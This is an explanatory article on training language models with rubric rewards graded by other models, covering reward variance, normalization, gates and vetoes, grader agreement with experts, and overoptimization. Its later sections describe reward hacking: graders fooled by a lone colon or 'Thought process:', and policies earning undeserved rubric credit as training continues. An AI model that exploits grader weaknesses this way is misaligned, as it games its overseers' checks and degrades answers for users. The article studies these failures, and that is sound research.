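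The study's title refers to non-verifiable domains, but its training questions came from Natural Questions, a public dataset with recorded answers. The retrieval score is a verifiable reward because it checks whether a passage contains one of those answer strings. It had at least 55% of the weight in every blend, and Bansal and colleagues report no run with the expert criteria alone. Their results show that expert criteria can improve a verifiable reward. A test on financial questions without answer strings would give stronger evidence about non-verifiable domains.

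### Accuracy and separation

A reward can also rank every response correctly and still teach slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with two properties. *Accuracy* is the share of response pairs that the reward puts in the right order. *Reward variance* measures how far apart it places the responses that the current policy tends to write:

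$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\right]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two responses sampled from the policy. If a reward gives three responses 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in the right order, it is perfectly accurate but hardly separates them.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$. If the variance falls by a factor of a thousand, this minimum time rises tenfold. Low variance makes the gradient small and also prevents it from growing quickly, so the policy can't leave the flat region soon. Training with a perfectly accurate reward can therefore be arbitrarily slow. For a simplified policy, they also prove that training can be fast with a reward that misorders almost every pair of responses, provided it scores one good response far above the rest.

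To test this, they treated an existing reward model as the truth and made a second version with the same ranking but compressed scores. This version had 100% accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. A policy trained with it improved more slowly than policies trained with reward models that ordered only 59% to 66% of the policy's response pairs correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. After one pass through the data, improvement in the true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The exact values mean little because they come from a handful of reward functions, one of them deliberately compressed.

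Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With less accurate rewards, the true reward stopped rising earlier and could fall as the policy learned to exploit them. High variance alone did not ensure the largest gain in true reward either. In a further experiment, the publicly available reward model with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score, but not in the true reward.

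Variance also depends on the policy. A reward that gives different scores to a weak policy's responses may give nearly the same score to all of a strong policy's responses. Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model differed from one policy to another, so a leaderboard that ranks reward models by accuracy on a fixed set of responses can't identify the best one for every training run.

The main experiments used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the rewards' standard deviation. Standard GRPO does, which largely removes the slow learning caused by small reward differences, if those differences are real. The division can't help if the rewards are identical, and it does harm if the differences are errors.

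### When the spread is noise

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as the sum of a response's true quality $f$ and a random error with variance $\tau^2$. The variance within a group is then roughly

$$\sigma_r^2 \approx \text{Var}(f) + \tau^2$$

When the responses are about equally good, $\text{Var}(f)$ is small, and the score differences that the division amplifies are mostly error. In an experiment with a learned reward model, removing the division raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7% to 52.6%. Removing it made little difference on mathematics problems with exact rewards.

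Such noise can push a response in the wrong direction, and larger errors do so more often. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) makes a similar split and assumes independent, normally distributed errors. Under that assumption, a response one standard deviation above the mean of its group of eight gets an advantage with the right sign about 86% of the time if the errors vary as much as true quality does, and 64% of the time if they are three times as large. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of agents, derives a lower bound on the error in each prompt's update. When the advantage is divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, halving the reward variance doubles this bound.

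Partial credit makes tiny differences more common. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) rewards recommendations by the share of people who named the same item. If only one response in a group matches an item anyone named, and only one person in 40 named it, division gives that response the same advantage as if all 40 had. Training diverged in one run with such rewards. A different model, with a control on length, trained normally, and division helped.

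*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) gives a theoretical defense of dividing, showing that it works as an adaptive step size that takes relatively larger steps on prompts where the rewards vary little. The analysis assumes that each question has one correct answer, so it doesn't account for grading noise. The two views are compatible because division is useful when the reward is reliable but risky when it is noisy.

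Developers can also exclude doubtful responses from the update. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) averaged the ratings of two graders and obtained a HealthBench score of 0.307. The two graders strongly disagreed on about 5% of responses. Replacing the rewards for those responses with the group mean, so that they had no effect on the update, raised the score to 0.347, slightly above the 0.339 obtained with the best single grader.

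### Vetoes and gates

A weighted sum gives responses usefully different scores, but it can rank a dangerous response above a safe one, as the sodium bicarbonate example showed. A *gate* sets the reward to zero unless the response meets an essential criterion. A *veto* sets it to zero if the response makes a particular mistake.

In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) used a veto to train a model that answers questions about images. Half of the reward came from the final answer and half from a rubric. If the grader confirmed that a response had made a listed mistake, the response lost both halves. A failed call to the grader didn't trigger the veto.

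Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever", and a rubric gives 5 points for saying that a feverish baby under three months old needs urgent care. It gives 2 points each for asking the baby's age, explaining how to take a temperature, advising fluids and advising light clothing. It subtracts 3 points for recommending aspirin, which is dangerous for children.

| Reply | Weighted sum | Gate on urgent care | Veto on aspirin | All-or-nothing groups |
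|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits urgent care, does everything else | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Covers only urgent care and age | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Covers everything, but recommends aspirin | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.38 |

The weighted sum ranks the short, safe reply last. To prevent both failures, a developer needs the gate to catch the missing advice and the veto to catch the aspirin.

The last column follows *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, in which a response earns a group's points only if it satisfies every criterion in the group. Here urgent care, age and avoiding aspirin form one group worth 10 points, and home care forms another worth 6. The group scores are added together, so a dangerous reply can still earn points for home care, but no longer enough to rank first.

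In that study, training on a plain sum raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria held out from training, which ask whether the response makes the right decision for the user. Grouping the same criteria without changing their wording recovered a third of that loss. The full method, which also rewrites each group and adds a condition that voids it, scored 35.0 on the conversation-specific criteria and 36.8 on the held-out ones. The policy therefore still made worse decisions than the untrained model, which had scored 54.1.

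The incentive was visible before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming an additional item without analyzing it raised the plain-sum reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. With the full method, the first edit raised the reward by 2.2 points and the second lowered it by 2.2.

Gates and vetoes can recreate the problem that partial credit was meant to solve. If only 10% of responses pass a gate, 43% of groups of eight contain only zeros. Normalization can also undo a gate. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) warns that rescaling scores within a group can give full credit to responses that all failed an essential criterion, so it restricts the rescaling. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) takes a softer approach, adjusting the credit for one criterion according to the criteria it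 depends on.

A veto also makes grading errors more harmful. If a rubric lists three mistakes and the grader wrongly reports each one 5% of the time, about 14% of flawless responses lose their entire score. It is unclear whether the veto in *V-Rubrics* was worth this risk, because Tian and colleagues didn't compare runs with and without it.

### Matching prompts and criteria

The prompt also affects whether a criterion separates responses. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should design prompts and criteria together. A broad request such as "explain machine learning" has so many good answers that the criteria become vague. But a model that rewrites the request to make it narrower may add a reference that the policy can't check.

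In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asked what testosterone level is safe in men. A simple rewrite changed the question to the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline, and the criteria required the figure 916 ng/dL and an attribution to that guideline. They sampled four responses from the policy. All four failed, and none of the six criteria distinguished between them.

Their own method extracts key points from the answers of several stronger models, then writes a scenario that requires those points. In the new version, a sports medicine consultant reviews a powerlifter whose hormone level is 1,450 ng/dL. One criterion is whether the response rules out natural causes, and another is whether it considers outside sources of the hormone. With this version, ten of the thirteen criteria separated the four responses.

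Zhang and colleagues keep only prompts on which the initial policy's pass rate is between 20% and 50%. If a single criterion had such a pass rate, between 83% and 99% of groups of eight would contain both passes and failures. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on the difficult prompts in Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests:

| Training | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
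| No reinforcement learning | 71.0 |
| Rubrics with the original prompts | 68.6 |
| Scenarios written without key points | 73.6 |
| Full method without the pass-rate filter | 69.7 |
| Full method | 76.5 |

With the original prompts, rubric training made the model slightly worse. The full method gained 5.5 points, though the model's IFEval score fell by 1.7. The filter seems to matter as much as the rewriting. But a pass rate describes the policy only at the time it is measured. As the policy improves, all its responses come to meet the criteria that once separated them. Scale AI's shifting weights are one way to address this.

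### Tasks with many steps

Longer tasks make it more likely that every attempt in a group fails. If an agent completes each step correctly 80% of the time and can't recover from an error, it finishes a 10-step task in 11% of attempts and a 20-step task in about 1%. If only the final result is rewarded, 40% of groups of eight attempts receive no reward on the shorter task, and 91% receive none on the longer one. When an attempt does succeed, every action in it gets the same credit, including the useless ones.

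Rewarding individual steps gives the policy more to learn from, but the reward has to measure progress. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents that received a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. This seems harmless, because the bonus is tiny compared with the reward for success. But suppose every attempt in a group fails and gets the same base reward $C$, plus a bonus $\lambda s_i$, where $s_i$ measures its predictions. The advantage is then

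$$A_i = \frac{\lambda s_i - \text{mean}(\lambda s)}{\text{std}(\lambda s)} = \frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)}$$

The factor $\lambda$ cancels, so making the bonus smaller doesn't weaken its effect. In groups where every attempt fails, the policy learns only to predict better, which an agent can do by staying in predictable situations. Training with these bonuses collapsed.

Developers can instead keep a rubric for the whole response but assign each criterion's credit to the relevant part. In *V-Rubrics*, the grader identifies the sentence that supports its verdict on a criterion, and only the text up to the end of that sentence receives the credit. A rubric reward for the whole response raised the average on four benchmarks from 66.25 to 67.74. Scoring the criteria separately and assigning credit this way raised it slightly further, to 68.04.

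Some agents might reach a correct final result by an unsafe route, so scoring the result alone isn't enough. *RUBAS* (2026) scores the conduct of an entire attempt on several dimensions, with criteria such as calling the right tool and avoiding unsafe inputs. If the agent violates a non-negotiable criterion, that whole dimension gets a penalty score, but the other dimensions still count. If two attempts break the same safety rule, the one that completes the task can therefore still rank above the one that fails it.

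## Can a frontier model serve as the grader?

Partial credit, gates and vetoes depend on correct verdicts from the grader. On ordinary answers, the best models agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other, though results vary widely between tasks. Training is a harder test of the grader because the policy learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly, including responses it overrates.

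### Checking and producing

In *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) use Sudoku to illustrate the case for model graders. A hard puzzle can take an expert a long time to solve, but anyone who knows the rules can check a finished grid. They argue that written criteria make professional work checkable in a similar way. Professionals wrote criteria for 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, then judged three models' reports against those criteria.

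Their results allow a rough comparison between writing reports and checking them. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 48.4% at writing reports, far behind GPT-5 at 65.9%, but the two models agreed with the professionals almost equally well when checking reports, scoring 77.9 and 78.3 out of 100. A model can therefore check work it couldn't have produced, at least when someone else has decided what to look for.

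Nobody has a complete set of rules for a good legal memo, as there is for Sudoku. Some criteria are also as hard to check as to satisfy. For example, a grader needs the same knowledge as the memo's writer to confirm that its main precedent is still good law. Wolfe's warning that models struggle to grade problems they can't solve applies to such criteria.

Criteria help most when they reduce the grader's work to simple comparisons. *AutoRubric* (2025) trains models to reason about images, using criteria that list the steps of a sound solution. The grader compares the model's written reasoning with this list and doesn't need to interpret the image.

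Using several criteria also averages out some errors. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the grader's errors on different criteria are independent and equally variable, the variance of the error in the total score is smaller by a factor of

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

The sodium bicarbonate rubric has six positive criteria, weighted 5, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2, which is equivalent to 22²/88, or 5.5, equally weighted criteria. If the grader's errors are independent, the typical error in the total is less than half the error on one criterion. But averaging doesn't help if a confident tone leads the grader to pass all six criteria wrongly.

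### Giving the grader hidden material

A grader can also see information that the policy lacks, much as an examiner has an answer key. Bhattarai and colleagues built a training method around this idea at Los Alamos National Laboratory, using about 100,000 scientific and technical documents:

1. A large model, GPT-OSS-120B, reads a document and writes questions about it, each with a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria.
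2. The policy, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes 32 answers to each question without seeing the document.
3. GPT-OSS-20B, a cheaper model, receives the source passage, the rubric and an answer, and awards points for each criterion.
4. Code divides the points by the total weight, and GRPO uses the result as the reward.

The expensive model writes each rubric once, and the cheap one grades at every step. The grader needs less scientific knowledge because it can compare an answer with the passage. The policy can't copy from the passage, so it has to answer from what it has learned. However, the grader may reject a correct claim because the passage doesn't mention it.

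On new questions from the same collection, the policy's average reward rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, compared with 41.8% for a model trained to imitate answers. GPT-OSS-20B also awarded these scores, so tests with answer keys are again the more independent check. The gains on those tests were smaller, with accuracy rising from 50.1% to 52.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA-Diamond. GPQA questions have four options, so the original model did no better than guessing, and some of the gain may come from following the answer format more reliably.

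Bhattarai and colleagues reported only one training run and did not measure how often their grader agreed with people. The gains suggest that the grader's verdicts were useful, but don't show how many were right.

### Measuring agreement with experts

The share of matching verdicts can be misleading. In the data that HealthBench provides for testing graders, 77% of the physicians' verdicts are "met", so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. Researchers therefore often use *macro-F1*, which, as *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains, gives equal weight to the two possible verdicts. It averages a score for each:

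$$F1_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \text{macro-F1} = \frac{F1_{\text{met}} + F1_{\text{not met}}}{2}$$

For the verdict "met", $TP$ is the number of criteria that both the grader and the expert mark as met, $FP$ is the number that only the grader marks as met, and $FN$ is the number that only the expert marks as met. The grader that always answers "met" has an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is 0.44. A perfect grader has a macro-F1 of 1, or 100 in studies that use percentages.

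HealthBench's own grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709. It agreed with physicians roughly as well as they agreed with each other, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). *MeditronFO* (2026) ran the same test on Gemma-4-31B, an open model much smaller than today's frontier systems. Gemma scored 0.698, and physicians scored 0.672 against their colleagues' verdicts.

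Matching physicians in this way is easier than it sounds, because a grader can do it while being about as erratic as one of them. Most cases had two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases. If each physician independently gave the typical verdict 87% of the time, two physicians would agree in 0.87² + 0.13², or 77%, of cases. A grader that always gave the typical verdict would agree with each physician 87% of the time.

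Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians agreed on clearly good or bad responses and disagreed on borderline ones. This is a problem for GRPO, which often has to rank similar responses from the same policy.

### Results from other professions

Several studies measure both kinds of agreement on the same material. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) tested newer graders on 52 HealthBench cases. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), professionals and a grader based on GPT-5 judged whether a model or a human expert had produced the better work. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) covers financial reports, and *MKA* (2026) covers professional tasks with objective criteria, such as computed values and required fields. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compares scores for business analysis,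 and *InsightPro* (2026) compares ratings of research ideas.

| Material | Measure | Grader and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | Macro-F1 | 0.667–0.674 | 0.728 |
| Finished professional work | Agreement | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Financial reports | Agreement | 84.8% | 81.1% |
| Objective professional criteria | Agreement | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Business analysis | Scores within 10 points | 40% | 46.7% |
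| Research ideas | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The measures differ between rows, so the last two columns can be compared only within a row. GPT-6 Astra graded the research ideas, and weaker models agreed less with the experts, down to 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B. That sample had only 72 ideas and three experts.

The gap in the fourth row is small but the most informative. Experts almost never disagreed on these criteria, so most of the grader's 3.8% disagreement is probably its own error. ProfBench shows a larger gap of this kind. Its experts had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.912 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but the best-aligned grader, Gemini-2.5-Pro, had a macro-F1 of only 79.2. As a grader, GPT-5 scored 90.2 in physics and 68.2 in chemistry, so a grader with a good average can still be weak in one field.

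More recent models did about as well in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 79.4 and 81.3 against expert verdicts in medicine and science, with about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The open model GPT-OSS-120B reached 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The study describes the frontier scores as similar to the agreement between experts on HealthBench and on *PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance tasks. But it doesn't report agreement between experts on its own data, so it is unclear how much the models could still improve.

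The choice of grader can matter more than these averages suggest. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, tested GPT-5, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on five clinical tasks. On three tasks, the best model agreed with physicians more than physicians agreed with each other, by 1 to 5 percentage points. On the other two, it fell short by 5 and 11 points. No model was best on all five tasks. On diagnostic cases scored with a 19-point rubric, Gemini matched the physicians' scores 68% of the time and physicians matched each other's 67% of the time, while GPT-5 and Claude matched them 30% and 28% of the time.

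Some of that disagreement may be harmless in training. GPT-5 graded those cases an average of 15 points lower than the physicians did, and harshness that lowers every response's score equally has no effect in GRPO. But the average doesn't show whether GPT-5 was equally harsh on every response.

### Misapplying good criteria

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested whether graders choose the better of two responses. They selected 1,147 difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response looked better. With human-written criteria, seven models chose the response that people preferred in 73% to 85% of pairs, far more often than with criteria they wrote themselves. A more capable grader didn't always do better: Gemini-3-Flash scored 85.3% and Gemini-3-Pro 82.5%. People's preferences are partly ambiguous, so some of the misses may not be mistakes, but the graders' explanations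 reveal four recurring failures:

- *They treat a requirement as optional.* A user needed a complete replacement for a function that places planets. The grader noted that one response didn't contain the full function, then chose it for its better explanation.
- *They change the priorities.* A request for a screenplay required a real NFL quarterback. The grader found that both responses failed this requirement, then counted the criteria met and picked the response with four out of five.
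- *They invent a tiebreaker.* Two replies about hydration met every criterion. The grader preferred one because it fitted healthy habits better, which was not in the rubric.
- *They won't reject a bad answer.* A user asked for code to translate every possible SQL database query into another format, which isn't feasible. A good response would have offered working code for a limited set of queries. The grader chose one that compiled but had only comments where the translation should have been.

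These failures occur when the grader combines its separate verdicts into an overall choice. With explicit aggregation, code combines the verdicts, so any failed requirement the grader has identified still counts. Implicit aggregation has given good results in training, but it leaves this step to the grader, which is a reason to be cautious about those results.

Code can't correct a wrong verdict on a single criterion. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) finds that graders of AI-written clinical notes are better at verifying what a note contains than at noticing what it leaves out. Models may also misjudge how much a missing fact matters. Two models jointly rated seven facts as critical, but a clinician agreed on only three. Naming the fact in the criterion should help, because the grader can then check for it.

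### Length, position and style

Without criteria, the models in RubricBench chose the preferred response in only 39% to 57% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In many pairs, the worse response was better formatted, more confident in tone, or at least one and a half times as long. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs with these features, so the result shows that the features can mislead graders, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

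A grader given criteria can still fail to notice that an answer is too long. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked Gemini-3-Flash to classify the length of replies in 100 synthetic conversations. It recognized 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. A policy trained with such a grader could make its answers longer with little risk of losing marks.

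Graders may also favor a response or an answer option because of where it appears in the prompt. Developers can present two responses in both orders and average the scores, and they can shuffle answer options. Scoring each response separately avoids bias from the order of the responses.

The evidence on whether graders favor their own style is mixed. GDPval's GPT-5 grader agreed less with professionals when it assessed work by capable OpenAI models, which *GDPval* links to models' tendency to favor their own answers. Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that models preferred their own output to better human work. But Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference on four clinical tasks. In ProfBench, OpenAI's o3 overscored its own reports by two to four percentage points and the other models' reports by one to three. The last two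 studies used written standards, which may reduce self-preference.

If the grader gives a fixed bonus to the policy's responses, the bonus cancels out in GRPO because the same policy writes every response in a group. But if the grader prefers a certain style, that preference can still change which response ranks highest.

### Why good agreement may not last

Some responses earn credit without containing an answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) showed that graders often accepted a response that was only a colon or an opening such as "Thought process:", even though they had the correct answer for comparison. Advanced commercial models were vulnerable too. Adding truncated answers, labeled as wrong, to the training data made a grader more resistant. It is unclear how well the newest graders resist such responses. Testing them on known tricks wouldn't be enough to find out, because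 a policy can discover new ones during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work in which policies fooled graders by adding long evaluations of their own answers.

A simple calculation shows why a test on ordinary answers can miss this danger. Suppose a certain phrase always makes the grader pass a response that should fail, and 1% of the policy's responses contain it. The phrase lowers the grader's measured accuracy by at most one percentage point. During training with groups of 16, about 15% of groups will contain the phrase at least once. If one response in a group has it and the other fifteen correctly fail, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.24 and the advantage of the undeserving response is

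$$\frac{1 - 1/16}{0.24} \approx 3.9$$

This is the largest advantage a response in a group of 16 can receive. Training makes the phrase more common, so the grader's error rate rises even though the grader hasn't changed.

Graders with similar agreement with human experts can differ greatly in reliability during training. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with experts was only four to six points below GPT-OSS-120B's, but when each served as the grader in training, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many credits that all three frontier models rejected. Developers can test whether known tricks fool a grader before training starts, but they also need to keep checking the policy's latest responses during training, using graders or experts that don't supply the reward.

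### Cost and suitable jobs

Human experts are too expensive to grade every attempt. In *GDPval*, an expert took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work for the first time, at an estimated cost of $86. A frontier model is far cheaper, but training requires so many grades that the cost still matters.

Wang and colleagues used language models to check about half of ProfBench's 7,347 pairs of responses and criteria. This cost $41.46 with Gemini-2.5-Pro and $0.70 with GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning effort they adjusted to the type of criterion. Both scored 78.2 after a deduction for favoring particular models. The Los Alamos experiment produced 2,048 responses per training step. If each response needed seven separate checks at those 2025 prices, one step would cost over $150 with Gemini and about $3 with GPT-OSS-120B, and 300 steps would cost more than $45,000 and about $900, respectively.

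Grading all the criteria in one call reduces the cost further. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend separate calls so that a verdict on one criterion doesn't influence the others. However, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that separate calls changed agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points.

A cheap grader that ranks finished systems correctly may still be too noisy for training. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini-3-Flash cost a fifth to a sixth as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ranked three research systems in the same order, but the two graders gave the same verdict on only 78.5% of criteria. Averaging over 65 questions hid most of these disagreements, but GRPO compares responses to one question at a time.

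Frontier models are most reliable when a criterion has a definite answer. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, Gemini-3-Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time on whether a reply was factually accurate, but only 38% to 58% on graded scales for qualities such as helpfulness. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found a similar pattern among five graders. They agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other when the criterion was verifiable, but only 58% and 66% as much on two subjective criteria. Even GPT-6 Astra agreed with experts less than the experts agreed with each other about whether a research idea was sound.

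For specialized judgments, a small model trained on expert scores may be a better choice than a frontier model. Buckley and colleagues adjusted a 32-billion-parameter model using physicians' scores from 2 to 46 cases per task. On three of the five tasks, the model agreed with physicians at least as well as they agreed with each other, while adding scored examples to the prompt gave inconsistent results. In grading college chemistry answers, an older small model trained for the task reached 86.8% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for Gemini-3-Flash with five examples.

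Developers can use disagreement between graders to decide which verdicts experts should review. In *FinResearchBench II*, three models disagreed on 616 of 4,052 verdicts, and human analysts also disagreed on 60% of those. But graders can all make the same mistake. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that having models clarify the criteria without human labels increased agreement among graders but not their agreement with people. Experts therefore also need to review a sample of unanimous verdicts, especially for criteria that can trigger a veto.

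## How does the quality of the grader limit what the trained model learns?

Training usually improves a policy at first, even when the grader makes mistakes. If training goes on long enough, the policy may earn more reward by exploiting those mistakes than by giving better answers. The quality of its answers can then fall while its reward keeps rising.

### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality of each response. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, and then trained policies against these smaller models.

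The imitation's score kept rising during training, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. In reinforcement learning, the true score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the original model. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly errors pull it down. The peak comes at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger reward models had nearly the same $\alpha$ but a smaller $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, for example, quality peaks at $d = 2.7$. Reducing $\beta$ by a fifth moves the peak to 4.5 and makes it about a third higher.

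The size of the policy mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher score and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points.

Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. Suppose the score is the true quality $q$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $z$. The share of any gain in the score that reflects real quality is then

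$$\frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in score is a real gain in quality, so quality still rises whenever the score does. If quality falls while the score rises, that suggests errors that break these assumptions, such as a grader consistently overrating a certain kind of response.

These results come from learned preference scores, and the "true" quality was also scored by a model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect.

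### A weak grader and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI looked for the same pattern in training with rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in the reward, graded the policies' answers to held-out prompts.

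Before choosing the two graders, they compared several candidates' verdicts with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained model. The table gives each type of error as a share of all verdicts.

| Grader | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
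| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Model size predicts these error rates poorly. GPT-OSS-20B did almost as well as the model six times its size, while the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited about a third of all criteria.

Even at an error rate of 10.3%, wrong credits make up a large share of all credits, because the untrained model's medical answers met only about 29% of their rubrics by weight. If the answers truly meet 30% of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini credits 30 − 6.8 + 10.3 = 33.5% of them, and 10.3/33.5, or 31%, of its credits are wrong. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives 15%.

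### How much of the new credit is undeserved?

These error rates describe the graders before training. To follow what happened during training, Mahmoud and colleagues checked 300 test prompts in each field every 25 steps. They call a criterion *newly credited* if the training grader marks it as met but didn't at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject.

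Suppose a rubric for the headache question has four criteria, and the training grader now marks all of them as met:

| Criterion | Weight | Credited at the previous check? | Panel members who reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names sudden onset as a warning sign | 5 | No | 3 of 3 |
| Says when to seek urgent care | 4 | No | 0 of 3 |
| Asks about blood thinners | 3 | No | 2 of 3 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes | 3 of 3 |

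The first three criteria are newly credited, with a total weight of 12. Only the first counts as exploited, because one panel member accepts the third. The exploitation rate is 5/12, or 42%. The last criterion doesn't enter the calculation because the policy had already earned that credit.

Some of the new credit was for things the panel agreed the answers didn't do. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

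A credit counts toward the rate only if every panel member objects to it, so the rate understates how often a majority of the panel would object. It may still overstate how often experts would object, because panel members don't always agree with experts.

The share of wrong credits could also rise harmlessly, if the policy runs out of real improvements while wrong credits continue at the same pace. But the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini also got worse. Its reward from the panel rose from 0.246 to 0.379 and then fell to 0.360, while its reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising.

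HealthBench scores for the two medical policies, which GPT-4.1 graded on 1,000 conversations, show a similar divergence:

| Training step | GPT-4o-mini as grader | GPT-OSS-120B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its improvement. (The reported figure is a quarter, but the study's scores give 19%.) Until then, it stayed within about one point of the policy trained with the strong grader. Its peak improvement was three quarters of the other policy's. Much of the weak grader's disadvantage therefore came from training too long. However, HealthBench is also a rubric, and when the panel compared answers without one, it preferred the untrained model's answers even to those of the policy trained with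 the strong grader.

More capable policies had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o-mini medical run on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. These policies received higher rewards from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. This fits the earlier finding that overoptimization depends little on policy size.

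These results all come from one training run per configuration. The panel is also made up of language models, so it may share blind spots with the graders it checks.

### What the graders got wrong

To classify the undeserved credits, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the explanations from both the training grader and the panel, and asked it to describe, without mentioning the subject matter, why the grader had failed. A smaller model then sorted 53,447 cases from the four runs. The examples in the table use the headache question.

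| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for sudden onset and a stiff neck. The reply mentions only sudden onset. |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning about bleeding in the brain. The reply says only that the headache "could be serious". |
| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a CT scan. The reply recommends "some tests". |

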